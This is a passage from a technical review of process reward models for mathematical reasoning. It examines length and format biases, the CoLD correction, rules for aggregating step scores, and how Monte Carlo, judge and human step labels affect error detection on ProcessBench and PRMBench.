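Length seems to have little effect on the score. The wordier, terser and reworded solutions all scored slightly lower than the originals, probably because of the GPT-4o rewriting itself. Subtracting the terse result from the wordy one removes most of that shared effect and leaves a difference of 0.00 for the Qwen PRM and 0.01 for the Skywork PRM.

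### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The amount of added text probably isn't the explanation. In Tiwari and colleagues' example, a step of about 15 words grows to 37, whereas the *CoLD* prompt specifies only a slight expansion.

The unit of measurement might matter more. *CoLD* plots single steps, while Tiwari and colleagues use only the lowest or last step score, so extra words could raise most of the step scores without changing the result. But if GPT-4o expanded the whole solution, the lowest or last step got wordier too, and a strong preference for length should have raised its score.

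Alternatively, the scores may have been too high to rise much. A PRM typically computes its score as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between its outputs for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose extra words always add 0.5 to d. A score of 0.50 then rises to 0.62, but a score of 0.95 rises only to 0.97, and a score of 0.99 to 0.994. The same bias raises the score about thirty times less at 0.99 than at 0.50, so it is harder to detect.

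This could well apply to the Qwen PRM, whose scores in the altered-numbers test must have started at an average of 0.85 or more. But a ceiling only stops scores from rising. If cutting words subtracted 0.5 from d, a score of 0.95 would drop to 0.92, and the wordy and terse versions would end up about 0.05 apart. The Qwen PRM's rounded averages are identical. Most of the scores would have to start at about 0.99 for a bias of this size to disappear in rounding. The altered-numbers test implies only that the Skywork PRM's scores started at an average of 0.45 or more, so the ceiling may not have mattered there.

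If the starting scores were high, the PRM had already scored most of these solutions as correct, so the test gives little evidence about whether extra words raise the score of a doubtful step. A length bias would do the most harm on doubtful steps.

Tiwari and colleagues reviewed by hand only the edits that had changed the score a lot, so they may also have removed some large changes from the averages, but probably too few to matter.

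It seems more likely that PRMs differ because their training labels differ. The PRM that *CoLD* uses for most of its experiments was trained on PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels, where longer steps may really be right more often. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) fits a logistic regression to these labels and reports a coefficient of 0.46 on the logarithm of step length. If that is a natural logarithm, doubling the length multiplies the odds of a "sound" label by 2^0.46, or about 1.4. A PRM trained on such labels could lower its loss by giving longer steps higher scores.

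There are two reasons not to rely on that coefficient. The regression counts neutral steps as unsound, so the coefficient may reflect only that short steps are often neutral. The table also lists identical coefficients for the intercept, computation steps and medium difficulty, which suggests that the sample contained only computation steps of medium difficulty.

The same study found the opposite tendency in GPT-5-mini, which was prompted to rate steps but not trained for the task. It called fewer steps sound than the human labellers did. The gap was 7 to 10 percentage points for steps of up to 200 characters and 30 points for longer ones. Long steps tend to come late in a solution, and GPT-5-mini was also much too strict about late steps, so this doesn't establish that length itself lowered the ratings. Still, the result makes it unlikely that every language model used as a scorer favours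 long steps.

Length can affect scores built from token probabilities for a separate reason. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that a small Qwen model gives longer steps a higher average log probability. The first token of a step is usually hard to predict, and it has less effect on the average when the step is long. If the first token has a log probability of −3 and the others −0.2, a step of 5 tokens averages −0.76 and a step of 50 tokens averages −0.26. The study was about choosing training data. Some PRMs also compute step scores from probabilities, but they use the ratio between two models' probabilities, so the effect of a first token that is hard to predict for both may largely cancel out.

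On balance, Tiwari and colleagues have the stronger result, because they name their models, report effect sizes and test edits in both directions. But their result covers only two PRMs and short solutions that probably scored well to begin with, so the result from *CoLD* may still hold for other PRMs or for weaker steps. Someone could settle this by giving the repeated steps from *CoLD* to all of these PRMs and reporting the change in d separately for steps that started with low, middling and high scores. There seems to be even less controlled evidence about length for ORMs on mathematics.

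### How *CoLD* tries to remove length

*CoLD* bases its correction on a causal graph in which a step S determines its own length L and correctness C, and both affect the PRM's prediction P. Other features, such as fluency, enter as noise N, which the researchers assume has a comparatively small effect. A good PRM would use only the path S → C → P, so the correction aims to remove the influence of length along S → L → P.

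In principle, one would take the score of the actual step and subtract the score of a step with the same length and no correct content. No such step exists, so the method approximates its score in two ways. One is a plain penalty proportional to length. The other is a bias estimator, a second model with 0.5 billion parameters that reads a scrambled copy of the step. The scrambling moves each token's number in the vocabulary up or down by as much as five, which usually gives an unrelated token. This destroys most of the meaning but keeps the token count. The corrected score is

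r\*(x) = r(x)·σ(b(x̃)) − c·σ(b(x̃)) − αℓ(x),

where r is the PRM's score, b is the estimator's output for the scrambled step x̃, σ squeezes that output into the range from 0 to 1, ℓ is the number of tokens, and c and α are constants. The remaining correction, joint training, trains the PRM and the estimator together. It adds a loss that pushes the correlation between r and length towards zero and the correlation between b and length away from zero.

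Collecting terms makes the formula easier to read:

r\*(x) = σ(b(x̃))·(r(x) − c) − αℓ(x).

Suppose that σ(b) is 0.3 for a short step and 0.6 for a long one, that r is 0.9 for both, and that c is 1.1, the best value when Llama-3-70B wrote the solutions. Leaving out the small last term, the short step gets −0.06 and the long one −0.12, so the long step scores lower, as intended. But for solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the best value of c was 0.7. The same two steps then get 0.06 and 0.12, and the correction rewards length in any step that the PRM scores above 0.7. This is hard to reconcile with the causal explanation. In that setting, the formula may just be a flexible way of rescaling scores.

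Joint training has a related problem. If longer steps are correct more often, even a perfect PRM's scores would correlate with length, so forcing that correlation to zero would make the trained PRM underrate long steps.

The practical results are better than these objections might suggest. The table shows Best-of-16 on MATH500 with solutions from Llama-3-70B, using the minimum step score:

| Correction | Problems solved (%) | Mean length of chosen solution |
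|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 556 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8 | 495 |
| Bias estimator only | 44.8 | 525 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0 | 370 |
| Joint training and estimator | 48.2 | 495 |
| All three | 49.2 | 313 |

(The paper also prints 43.2 for the penalty alone. The average beside that figure matches 44.8.)

The full method solves 22 more of the 500 problems. Sixteen of those gains don't require retraining the PRM, so better training isn't the whole explanation. A plain length penalty doesn't improve accuracy, possibly because some solutions need to be long. In the full method, raising the penalty weight α from 0.0001 to 0.1 cuts accuracy from 49.2% to 38.8%.

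The drop in length is partly a result of the test's design. Each set of 16 candidates held 8 original solutions and 8 lengthened copies, so a scorer that always chose the original over its copy would choose much shorter solutions and get exactly the same answers. The lengths also don't show that the uncorrected PRM preferred the copies. If the originals averaged 370 and the copies were twice as long, a PRM that ignored length would choose solutions averaging 555, almost exactly the figure in the first row. We can't tell without the average length of the candidates, which *CoLD* doesn't report. The same problem applies to the Qwen PRM, which *CoLD* also tests and whose chosen solutions averaged 595.

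Swapping copies for originals can't raise accuracy, since they share an answer, so the corrected PRM must sometimes have picked a different solution altogether. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the policy. On MATH500, the full method solved one more problem with MetaMath-Mistral-7B and five more with MuggleMath-13B. It raised accuracy more with stronger policies, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The chosen solutions there were longer, at about 650 to 1,050, though still far shorter than a long reasoning trace. The α used also had the best average accuracy on the test problems themselves, so a little of the improvement may come from tuning.

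### More steps can lower the score

Even if a PRM ignored length completely, the aggregation rule could make the score of a whole solution depend on it. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 100. Compare both with a 10-step solution in which one of the middle steps scores 0.20:

| Aggregation rule | 10 steps at 0.98 | 100 steps at 0.98 | 10 steps, one at 0.20 |
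|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Geometric mean | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Last step | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Under the product rule, the short solution with a probable mistake beats the long one in which every step looks fine.

Multiplying step scores lowers the scores of long solutions, which is sometimes correct. If a score of 0.98 means that one such step in fifty is wrong, a solution with 100 of these steps has a 13% chance of being free of mistakes, which is what the product gives. But if the PRM gives 0.98 to any step in which it detects no error, the product penalizes long solutions heavily just for their length. The penalty would be largest on reasoning traces with hundreds of steps.

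The minimum has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a PRM mistakenly gives 1% of good steps a score below 0.5. A flawless 10-step solution has a 90% chance of avoiding such a score, but a flawless 100-step solution has only a 37% chance. Taking the maximum favours longer solutions, because an extra step can raise the maximum but can't lower it if the other scores stay the same. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that solve problems by calling software tools, found that selecting solutions by their maximum score worked best. It attributes the product's poor result partly to its bias towards short solutions.

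Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, derives how deleting a step changes the product and the geometric mean of a solution's step scores. Assume for now that a solution has T steps with scores s₁ to s_T, and that deleting one doesn't change the other scores. Deleting step k changes the logarithm of the product by −log s_k, so deleting any step that scored below 1 raises the product, even if the argument needs that step. The logarithm of the geometric mean changes by (ā − log s_k)/(T − 1), where ā is the average of the log scores, so it rises only if the deleted step scored below the geometric mean. For step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the 0.7 raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65 but the geometric mean only from 0.82 to 0.87.

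When a step is deleted, a real PRM rescores the remaining steps and may give them lower scores if they depend on the missing one. Zheng therefore also tested deletion on seven scoring models, using sets of 32 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model. He deleted a step from one solution, replaced another candidate in the set with the shortened version, and checked whether the Best-of-32 choice changed. It changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean for every model on both GSM8K and MATH500, by 9.6 percentage points on average.

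With the Qwen PRM on MATH500, the choice changed for 17 of 302 problems under the product and 11 under the geometric mean, a gap small enough to be chance. The product didn't lower this PRM's accuracy on the unedited sets either. It solved 372 of the 500 MATH500 problems and the geometric mean solved 369, although the two rules chose different solutions for 216 of them. The product's effect on length follows from the arithmetic, but how much it hurts depends on the PRM and on how much the candidates differ in length.

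### Where one step ends and the next begins

Most systems split solutions into steps by layout, so layout can affect the number of steps. If the policy spreads a one-line derivation over six lines without changing the reasoning, it counts as six steps. With every step scored at 0.98, the derivation's contribution to the product of step scores falls from 0.98 to 0.89.

How a solution is split into steps can also change the step scores. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues warn that a PRM may mark down a valid fragment if the cut comes at an awkward point, but they don't measure how often this happens. A line that ends with "so the total cost is" contains no claim that anyone could check.

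*PRPO* (2026), a method for training policies with PRM scores, avoids explicit markers because some models don't write them consistently. It cuts each response at the k points where the policy was least certain about its next token, keeping a minimum distance between cuts. If k is fixed, every response has the same number of segments, so the product of their scores doesn't inherently favour short responses. But long responses would have longer segments, so any preference for long steps would again raise their scores.

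No one seems to have run the simple experiment of splitting one set of solutions in several ways, without changing a word, and reporting how much the scores and the choice of solution change.

### Boxes, headings and connectives

The best evidence on answer format comes from RewardBench, a popular test set of paired responses in which a reward model passes if it scores the better response higher. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that in every maths pair the better solution happened to put its answer in a LaTeX box, while the worse one gave it under the heading "# Answer". When they swapped the two formats and left the reasoning alone, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Correct solutions scored lower than before, and incorrect ones scored higher.

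Even the worst-affected model scored 73%, well above the 50% that guessing would give, so it relied on more than the format. Because the swap changes both solutions at once, it can't separate a bonus for boxes from a penalty for headings. The ten models tested were preference models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, that score whole responses. Nobody appears to have run the swap on mathematical reward models, but they could easily learn the same cue, since a boxed answer makes a solution look finished and finished solutions are more often right.

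As a remedy, Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with an extra loss term, α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², which penalises different scores for a response y and its paraphrase ỹ. On the coding and maths pairs, the edits lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 20.7 points on average and the new model's by 15.8. Some of the robustness gained from training on ordinary conversation therefore carried over to maths and code, but most of the weakness remained.

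The evidence that connectives raise the score is weaker. Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to search for strings that raised the scores of flawed solutions. For the Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, the strings consisted largely of formatting tokens and words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". This suggests that connectives can raise scores, but the optimiser chose a hundred tokens for their combined effect, so one ordinary "therefore" may have no effect. A direct test would add and remove connectives in otherwise identical steps, including steps where the conclusion doesn't follow.

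### Are PRMs "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues base their claim that PRMs are fluency detectors partly on these wording edits. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar claim, arguing that PRMs learn to reward fluency and local plausibility because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones in their training data.

In the tests on wording, scores hardly moved when GPT-4o reworded a solution, padded it, trimmed it or reordered a step. This rules out a strong response to particular words or to length, at least for these solutions. It doesn't show whether the reward models respond to reasoning or to fluency, because the edits left both unchanged.

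The claim has to rest on the other results, which are mixed. The Skywork PRM's weak reaction to false assumptions fits the claim, but the Qwen PRM's strong reaction to altered numbers doesn't. A policy trained on the smaller Skywork PRM's scores lost part of its gain when GPT-4o reworded its solutions, so this PRM evidently responds to some feature of style, though not necessarily fluency.

The missing test is a clumsy solution that is correct. Take the problem about Jeff's walk to work and back, where the right answer is 30 miles:

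- Clumsy and correct: "3 mile go, 3 mile for back, is 6 one day. 5 time in week so 6 × 5, make 30 mile."
- Fluent and wrong: "Jeff's work is 3 miles away, and he makes the journey 5 times a week. He therefore walks 3 × 5 = 15 miles."

A fluency detector scores a fluent but wrong solution above a clumsy but correct one, and a checker of reasoning does the reverse. Adding a fluent correct version and a clumsy wrong one shows how much the score changes with correctness at each level of fluency, and with fluency at each level of correctness. A PRM might respond to both, for instance by checking arithmetic well but taking 0.2 off any solution with broken grammar. Measuring both effects would be much more useful than deciding whether to call the PRM a fluency detector.

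Wu and colleagues came close to running this test. Their edits included typing errors, missing words and swapped letters, but they applied none of them to mathematics, perhaps because one wrong character can change an equation. Researchers should be able to avoid this by damaging only the prose and leaving the numbers and symbols intact. People would then have to confirm that each edited solution still has only one reasonable reading, because a PRM should mark down a step that nobody can follow.

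## Does a process reward model check the steps or the final answer?

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. Some PRMs estimate whether the step is correct, and others estimate how likely the solution is to end with the right answer, which reinforcement learning calls a value function. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the term PRM for both. Which one a PRM learns depends largely on its training labels.

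### A wrong step can earn a perfect label

A Monte Carlo label records only how often the model that finishes the solution reaches the known answer. Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, and the solution says "Cancel the 6 on top with the 6 below, which leaves 1/4." Cancelling digits is invalid, but 1/4 happens to be right. All eight completions will probably reach 1/4, so the hard and soft labels are both 1, and running a thousand completions would not change them.

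Other wrong steps get good labels because the completing model sometimes repairs them. If it repairs a wrong step in one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and the hard label marks the step as right, is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A correct first step in a problem so hard that the model solves it from there only one time in ten has the same 57% chance of a good hard label, and the soft label averages 0.1 in both cases. A stronger completing model would label the correct step more accurately, but it would also repair more errors and so mislabel more wrong steps.

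The labels also contain sampling noise. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the fraction of successes in eight attempts has a standard deviation of 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the label as a count of successes out of N attempts rather than the exact chance. This helps with the noise, but the count still measures how often attempts succeed, not whether the step is correct.

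### Better at choosing answers, worse at finding errors

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared the sources of step labels by training four PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. They tested each PRM with Best-of-8 on seven maths benchmarks, where it picks the solution with the highest product of step scores out of eight. They also used ProcessBench, where the PRM has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and error-free solutions, so a PRM that accepts every solution scores 0.

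| Step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

From the second row to the last, the PRMs rank in exactly the opposite order on the two tests, but the evidence for the ProcessBench order is much stronger. There, the PRM trained on human labels beats the Monte Carlo PRM by 16 points with less than a third of the data. At Best-of-8, the Monte Carlo PRM leads by one point, and about two thirds of that lead comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. Taking the most common answer among the eight solutions, with no reward model, gives 66.2%, which beats all four PRMs.

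The human labels also cover different solutions, all to problems from one dataset, MATH. Comparing the Monte Carlo and judge labels is cleaner because both cover the same 860,000 solutions. The reversal still appears in that comparison, but it shrinks to 0.6 points at Best-of-8 and 6.4 on ProcessBench.

More data doesn't seem to close the gap. Zhang and colleagues write that Monte Carlo labels can still benefit from scale, because their own data did better than the smaller Math-Shepherd set. But in an earlier trial with several times as much data, about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each, the F1 was 40.2.

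The Monte Carlo PRM fails mainly on hard problems. On GSM8K it has a higher F1 than the human-labelled PRM, 74.0 against 68.2. On OlympiadBench it locates only 12.7% of the errors, compared with 35.7% for the human-labelled PRM, and accepts only 41.3% of the error-free solutions, compared with 87.3%. A different cut-off for calling a step wrong would raise one of these accuracies and lower the other, so the cut-off alone does not explain why both are lower. This pattern is consistent with how the labels are made. When the completing model solves nearly every problem, its success is a good sign that the steps so far are correct. On hard problems it often fails even from a correct step, and the PRM learns to give such steps lower scores.

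### Right answers with faulty steps

Best-of-N counts any solution with the right final answer as a success, so it can only penalise a PRM for correctly giving a low score to a right answer with a bad argument. Such solutions are common. Zhang and colleagues had people check right-answer solutions from a Qwen policy, and a substantial share contained errors, especially on harder problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted similar solutions from Qwen3-4B, after it was trained on final answers, into six types. In one type, "miracle steps", the model reaches a crucial result by a leap that the human annotators couldn't follow.

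ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each PRM located the error. Their averages give the 7 cases from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, so the last column here shows the rate recalculated over all 521.

| PRM | Published average (%) | All cases pooled (%) |
|---|---|---|
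| Math-Shepherd 7B | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Skywork 7B | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| Trained on human labels, 7B | 38.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 72B | 58.1 | 65.6 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math-PRMs are the final models of the team that ran the test, and every other PRM the team tested averaged below 50%. Skywork's published average depends heavily on the four GSM8K errors it found, out of seven. The test requires a PRM to identify the exact step where the error occurs, so some of the misses may be cases where the PRM flagged the wrong step.

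Monte Carlo labels are an obvious reason for the low rates, since a faulty step that led to the right answer usually gets a good label. They can't be the only reason, because the PRM with human labels also missed most of these errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* attributes the missed errors to training data that contains more correct steps than incorrect ones.

### Does the last step decide the score?

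Zhang and colleagues also recorded which step received the lowest score, since that step has the most influence when step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product. For four open PRMs (Math-Shepherd, Skywork 7B and two versions of EurusPRM), the lowest-scoring step was the final one in more than 40% of responses. The final step usually contains the answer, so they concluded that these PRMs had shifted from judging steps to judging answers. The proportion was much lower for their own PRMs.

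A PRM that used every step and perfectly predicted whether a solution would be right would produce a similar figure. Its score would end near 0 for every wrong solution and near 1 for every right one, so most wrong solutions would get their lowest score at the end. Probably a third or more of the individual responses were wrong, since even majority voting over them got only 66.2% of the problems right. A rate a little above 40% is therefore weak evidence that a PRM looks only at the answer. The deletion tests by Xu and colleagues count against that idea, because removing everything except the final answer changed the smaller Skywork PRM's scores more than any other deletion did.

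Zhang and colleagues attribute the drift to tuning PRMs for Best-of-N, but they didn't compare a PRM before and after such tuning. The labels alone could explain the drift, because EurusPRM derives its step scores from a model trained on whole-solution labels and Math-Shepherd uses Monte Carlo labels.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the drift more clearly. They wanted to train a PRM from final answers alone. After each step, their PRM estimated the probability that the solution so far contained an error. In a preliminary version, they used the highest of these estimates as the estimate for the whole solution and trained it to match whether the final answer was wrong. The PRM soon turned into an ORM, giving a meaningful score after the last step and a trivial constant after every earlier one. Because the last score depends on the whole solution,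 it could satisfy the loss by itself, and the training did not require the earlier scores to be informative.

Jia and colleagues' remedy was a weighted average over all the steps, with larger weights for steps that the PRM rates as probably wrong. If p(t) is the PRM's estimate after step t, the step's weight is proportional to e^(p(t)/α), where a small α concentrates the weight on the most suspicious steps. Every step keeps some weight, so the early ones always affect the average. Trained on Math-Shepherd solutions with only the final answers as labels, the PRM scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, which tests error finding. A PRM trained on the Monte Carlo step labels for the same dataset scored 27.8. Jia and colleagues chose α on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but the advantage also holds on the other three parts.

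They then replaced the final-answer labels with whole-solution labels derived from PRM800K, which record whether people found an error anywhere in the solution. With the best α, the resulting PRM nearly matched one trained on all the human step labels. This suggests that final-answer labels are weak mainly because they count solutions with faulty reasoning as correct when the answer is right, and that knowing exactly where the error is matters less. However, this is one comparison on one 4-billion-parameter model, and they apparently chose α on the test itself.

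One could test directly whether a PRM checks steps or final answers by editing correct solutions in two ways. The first edit changes only the final answer. The second puts an error in a middle step and leaves everything after it unchanged, including the correct answer. A PRM that checks answers would respond only to the first edit, and one that checks steps would respond to both.

### Keeping the labels that two methods agree on

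Zhang and colleagues propose fixing this by keeping only the solutions on which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agree. A PRM trained on the 40% that passed this filter located errors far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter hardly changed best-of-8 performance.

They repeated the comparison with 3 million solutions, of which 1.5 million passed the filter. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were much better afterwards. They also tried requiring more of the eight completions to succeed before counting a step as correct, and performance fell as the requirement rose. Both results make sense if the aim is to judge steps. If one completion in eight succeeds, the right answer can still be reached from that step, but a soft label would give the step only 0.125,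 penalising a correct step because the rest of the problem is hard.

The filter removes or mislabels most solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. Completions from the faulty step usually reach the right answer too, so the Monte Carlo labels show no error. If the judge finds the error, the two methods disagree and the filter removes the solution. If the judge misses it, the solution stays in the training set as an example of correct reasoning. The PRM is therefore trained on almost no correctly labelled examples of this kind, and has to learn to detect such errors from solutions whose answers were wrong.

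Even so, the final 7B PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the 72-billion-parameter judge that had helped label its data scored only 61.2. Labels that both flawed methods agreed on were apparently better than labels from either method alone. The larger training set probably helped too, because a PRM trained on the smaller filtered set had only matched the judge-trained PRM's score of 46.5.

A 72B process reward model (PRM) scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in reasoning steps, and 69.3% at Best-of-8, which tests whether it can choose the best of eight answers. A Qwen outcome reward model (ORM) of the same size scored 68.9% at Best-of-8 but only 38.9 on ProcessBench. Two reward models can therefore be almost equally good at choosing answers even when one scores twice as high at finding errors.

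Fuller results from Zhang and colleagues only partly support their advice to use the last step's score with Monte Carlo labels. The last step's score beat the minimum and the product of all the step scores for a Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data (65.4%, against 64.3% for the product), but the product was better for two other PRMs with the same kind of labels.

### The case for forecasting success

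So far, forecasting has looked like a defect. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, argues that it is what a reward model should do. An ordinary preference reward model learns only from its score at the end of a response, and its scores before that are mostly noise. Nikulkov wants the score after k tokens to be the expected final score:

r(k) = E[r(K) | the prompt and the first k tokens],

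where K is the length of the full response. The method, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two penalties to the usual loss. One is the squared difference between each score and the final score, (r(k) − r(K))². The other is the squared difference between neighbouring scores, (r(k−1) − r(k))². Training treats the later score in each pair as a fixed target, so only the earlier score moves. Squared error leads to an expectation because the best single guess is the mean. If half the responses with a given opening end at 0 and half end at 4, the guess with the lowest average error is 2.

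With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, training the reward model as a value function raised its accuracy at picking the better of two responses from 60.1% to 88.9% when it was given only the first half of each. Its accuracy on full responses stayed at about 93.5%. The large gain suggests that reward models don't implicitly act as value functions without this training.

A forecast can also locate errors, because it should drop after a bad step. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score fell sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as later numbers were right. For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on final-answer labels and judged each step by the change in score. The F1 was 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the best earlier method that uses only final answers, and far below the 73.5 of the 7B Qwen PRM. Some of that gap comes from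 the approach itself. The forecast for 16/64 wouldn't drop when the solution cancels the sixes, because the result, 1/4, is still correct, and it could drop after a correct step that makes the rest of the problem harder.

Nikulkov accepts that the score measures the expected outcome, "not intrinsic prefix quality". In reinforcement learning, the expected outcome is often more useful. PPO, a common training algorithm, normally trains a separate model, the value function, to work out which tokens raised the reward. Using the coherent reward model as both the reward model and the value function cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar validation scores. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a related method by Setlur and colleagues, which rewards a step for how much it raises the chance of success.

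The forecasts have two weaknesses. They depend on which policy writes the rest of the response, so a step that a weak policy can't build on may be excellent for a strong one. They are also trained to predict the reward model's own final score, so if that score favours a boxed answer, they will learn to favour responses that seem likely to end in one. Nikulkov also found that the scores only approximated the expected values. The training responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning traces.

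A newer paper, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compares the two kinds of label using PRMs built on Qwen3-4B. One PRM learned from human step labels, and the other, a value model, learned to predict the final result from every step.

| Test | Value model | Human step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N on MATH500 (%) | 73.9 | 69.1 |
| Beam search on MATH500 (%) | 75.2 | 59.8 |
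| Policy accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) | 62.9 | 59.0 |
| ProcessBench F1 | 37.6 | 56.6 |

The reversal is much larger here than in the 2025 study, and it extends to search and training. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that value models would suit search, since the step most likely to be correct may not be the one most likely to lead to the answer. However, the set-up favours the value model, because best-of-N used the last step's score, the natural choice for a forecast, and the human-labelled PRM was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K. In reinforcement learning, neither PRM improved on a plain answer check, which reached 63.0%.

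A PRM can be good at both forecasting and checking. The 7B Qwen PRM scored 74.1% at Best-of-N in the same experiments and 70.5 on ProcessBench. Gan and colleagues also built a PRM that carries forward a probability that the reasoning is currently valid and updates it at every step. Trained on final answers alone, it scored 56.2 on ProcessBench, against 37.6 for the value model. When human step labels were added, it scored 65.8 on ProcessBench and 74.4% at Best-of-N. So a PRM can learn a good deal about errors from final answers, provided the training method doesn't simply give every step the same target.

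### How well models locate errors in 2026

The latest PRM covered here is from November 2026. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained generative PRMs that judge a step after reading both the earlier and later steps of the solution. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists results for GenPRM-32B, another generative PRM, using a majority vote over eight assessments.

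| Model | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 73.5 |
| GPRM 4B | 74.3 |
| GPRM 14B | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 72B | 78.3 |
| GenPRM 32B, eight votes | 82.6 |
| o1-mini as judge | 87.9 |

The 7B Qwen PRM scored 73.5 in one study and 70.5 in another, so the smaller gaps between scores mean little. The main advance in *GPRM* is that a 4-billion-parameter model now does about as well as the 7B model from early 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 with no special training as a PRM, still scores higher than all these PRMs. A PRM that reads the later steps can also see the final answer, so it could use that answer to guess whether an earlier step was wrong.

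General models have improved a great deal since then. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to locate errors and first tested it on 200 solutions from the two easier parts of ProcessBench. Claude found the exact step of the error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 error-free ones, for an F1 of 90.6. Unlike the PRMs, it had the reference solution to compare with. Nine of its 15 misses were off by only one step, so some may reflect disagreement about where an error begins.

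High scores on ProcessBench may not carry over to harder material. The survey reports that on Hard2Verify, a more difficult benchmark, the 72B Qwen PRM has an error-location F1 of 37.3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025, has 52.5.

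## Why do plausible but wrong steps get high scores?

On PRMBench, a test set of solutions with planted errors, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepts 95.4% of the correct steps but rejects only 30.7% of the wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, from June 2026, calls this pattern overcredit bias and partly blames the surplus of correct steps in the training data. It reports these rates for five models:

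| Model | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) | Estimated separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM 7B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 1.2 |
| ReasonEval 7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 0.9 |
| ThinkPRM 7B | 83.3 | 50.9 | 1.0 |
| GenPRM 7B | 52.3 | 73.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 | 1.2 |

ThinkPRM and GenPRM are generative reward models, and GPT-4o is a general model prompted to judge steps. According to the paper, existing models consistently accept too many steps, but GenPRM rejects almost half of the correct ones.

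The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates how many standard deviations separate a model's average scores for correct and wrong steps, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Unlike the two rates, this separation doesn't depend on the model's cut-off for accepting a step. By this rough measure, the Qwen PRM distinguishes correct from wrong steps about as well as GPT-4o does, but it accepts more steps of both kinds.

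### What PRMBench counts as wrong

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include an error of a chosen type. The 6,216 cases average 13 steps, about two of them wrong, so they are far shorter than a long reasoning trace. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved more than 92% of the rewrites. The Qwen PRM's rejection rate varies enormously between the eight error types:

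| Error type | What the faulty steps do | Rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Add something the solution doesn't need | 3.5 |
| Circular reasoning | Loop back to an earlier step | 16.3 |
| Missing premise | Leave out a necessary condition | 18.1 |
| Deception | Alter a correct statement subtly | 37.3 |
| Contradiction | Conflict with another step | 37.6 |
| Wrong domain | Apply a rule that holds only elsewhere | 39.1 |
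| False statement | Contradict an established fact | 43.3 |
| Confident falsehood | State something false with certainty | 60.5 |

A redundant step needn't be false, so a PRM that judges correctness should usually accept it. The 30.7% therefore includes steps that the PRM was right to accept. Across only the last five types, weighted by their number of faulty steps, the Qwen PRM still rejects only about 43%. The high rejection rate for confident falsehoods suggests that a confident tone does little to stop the PRM from rejecting a false step.

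Even in those five types, some labels are doubtful. In one published example, GPT-4o adds a detour through the formula for a sum of sines to a problem about a product. Eight steps count as wrong, although one is just a correct statement of the formula and another is a correct remark that the detour doesn't help.

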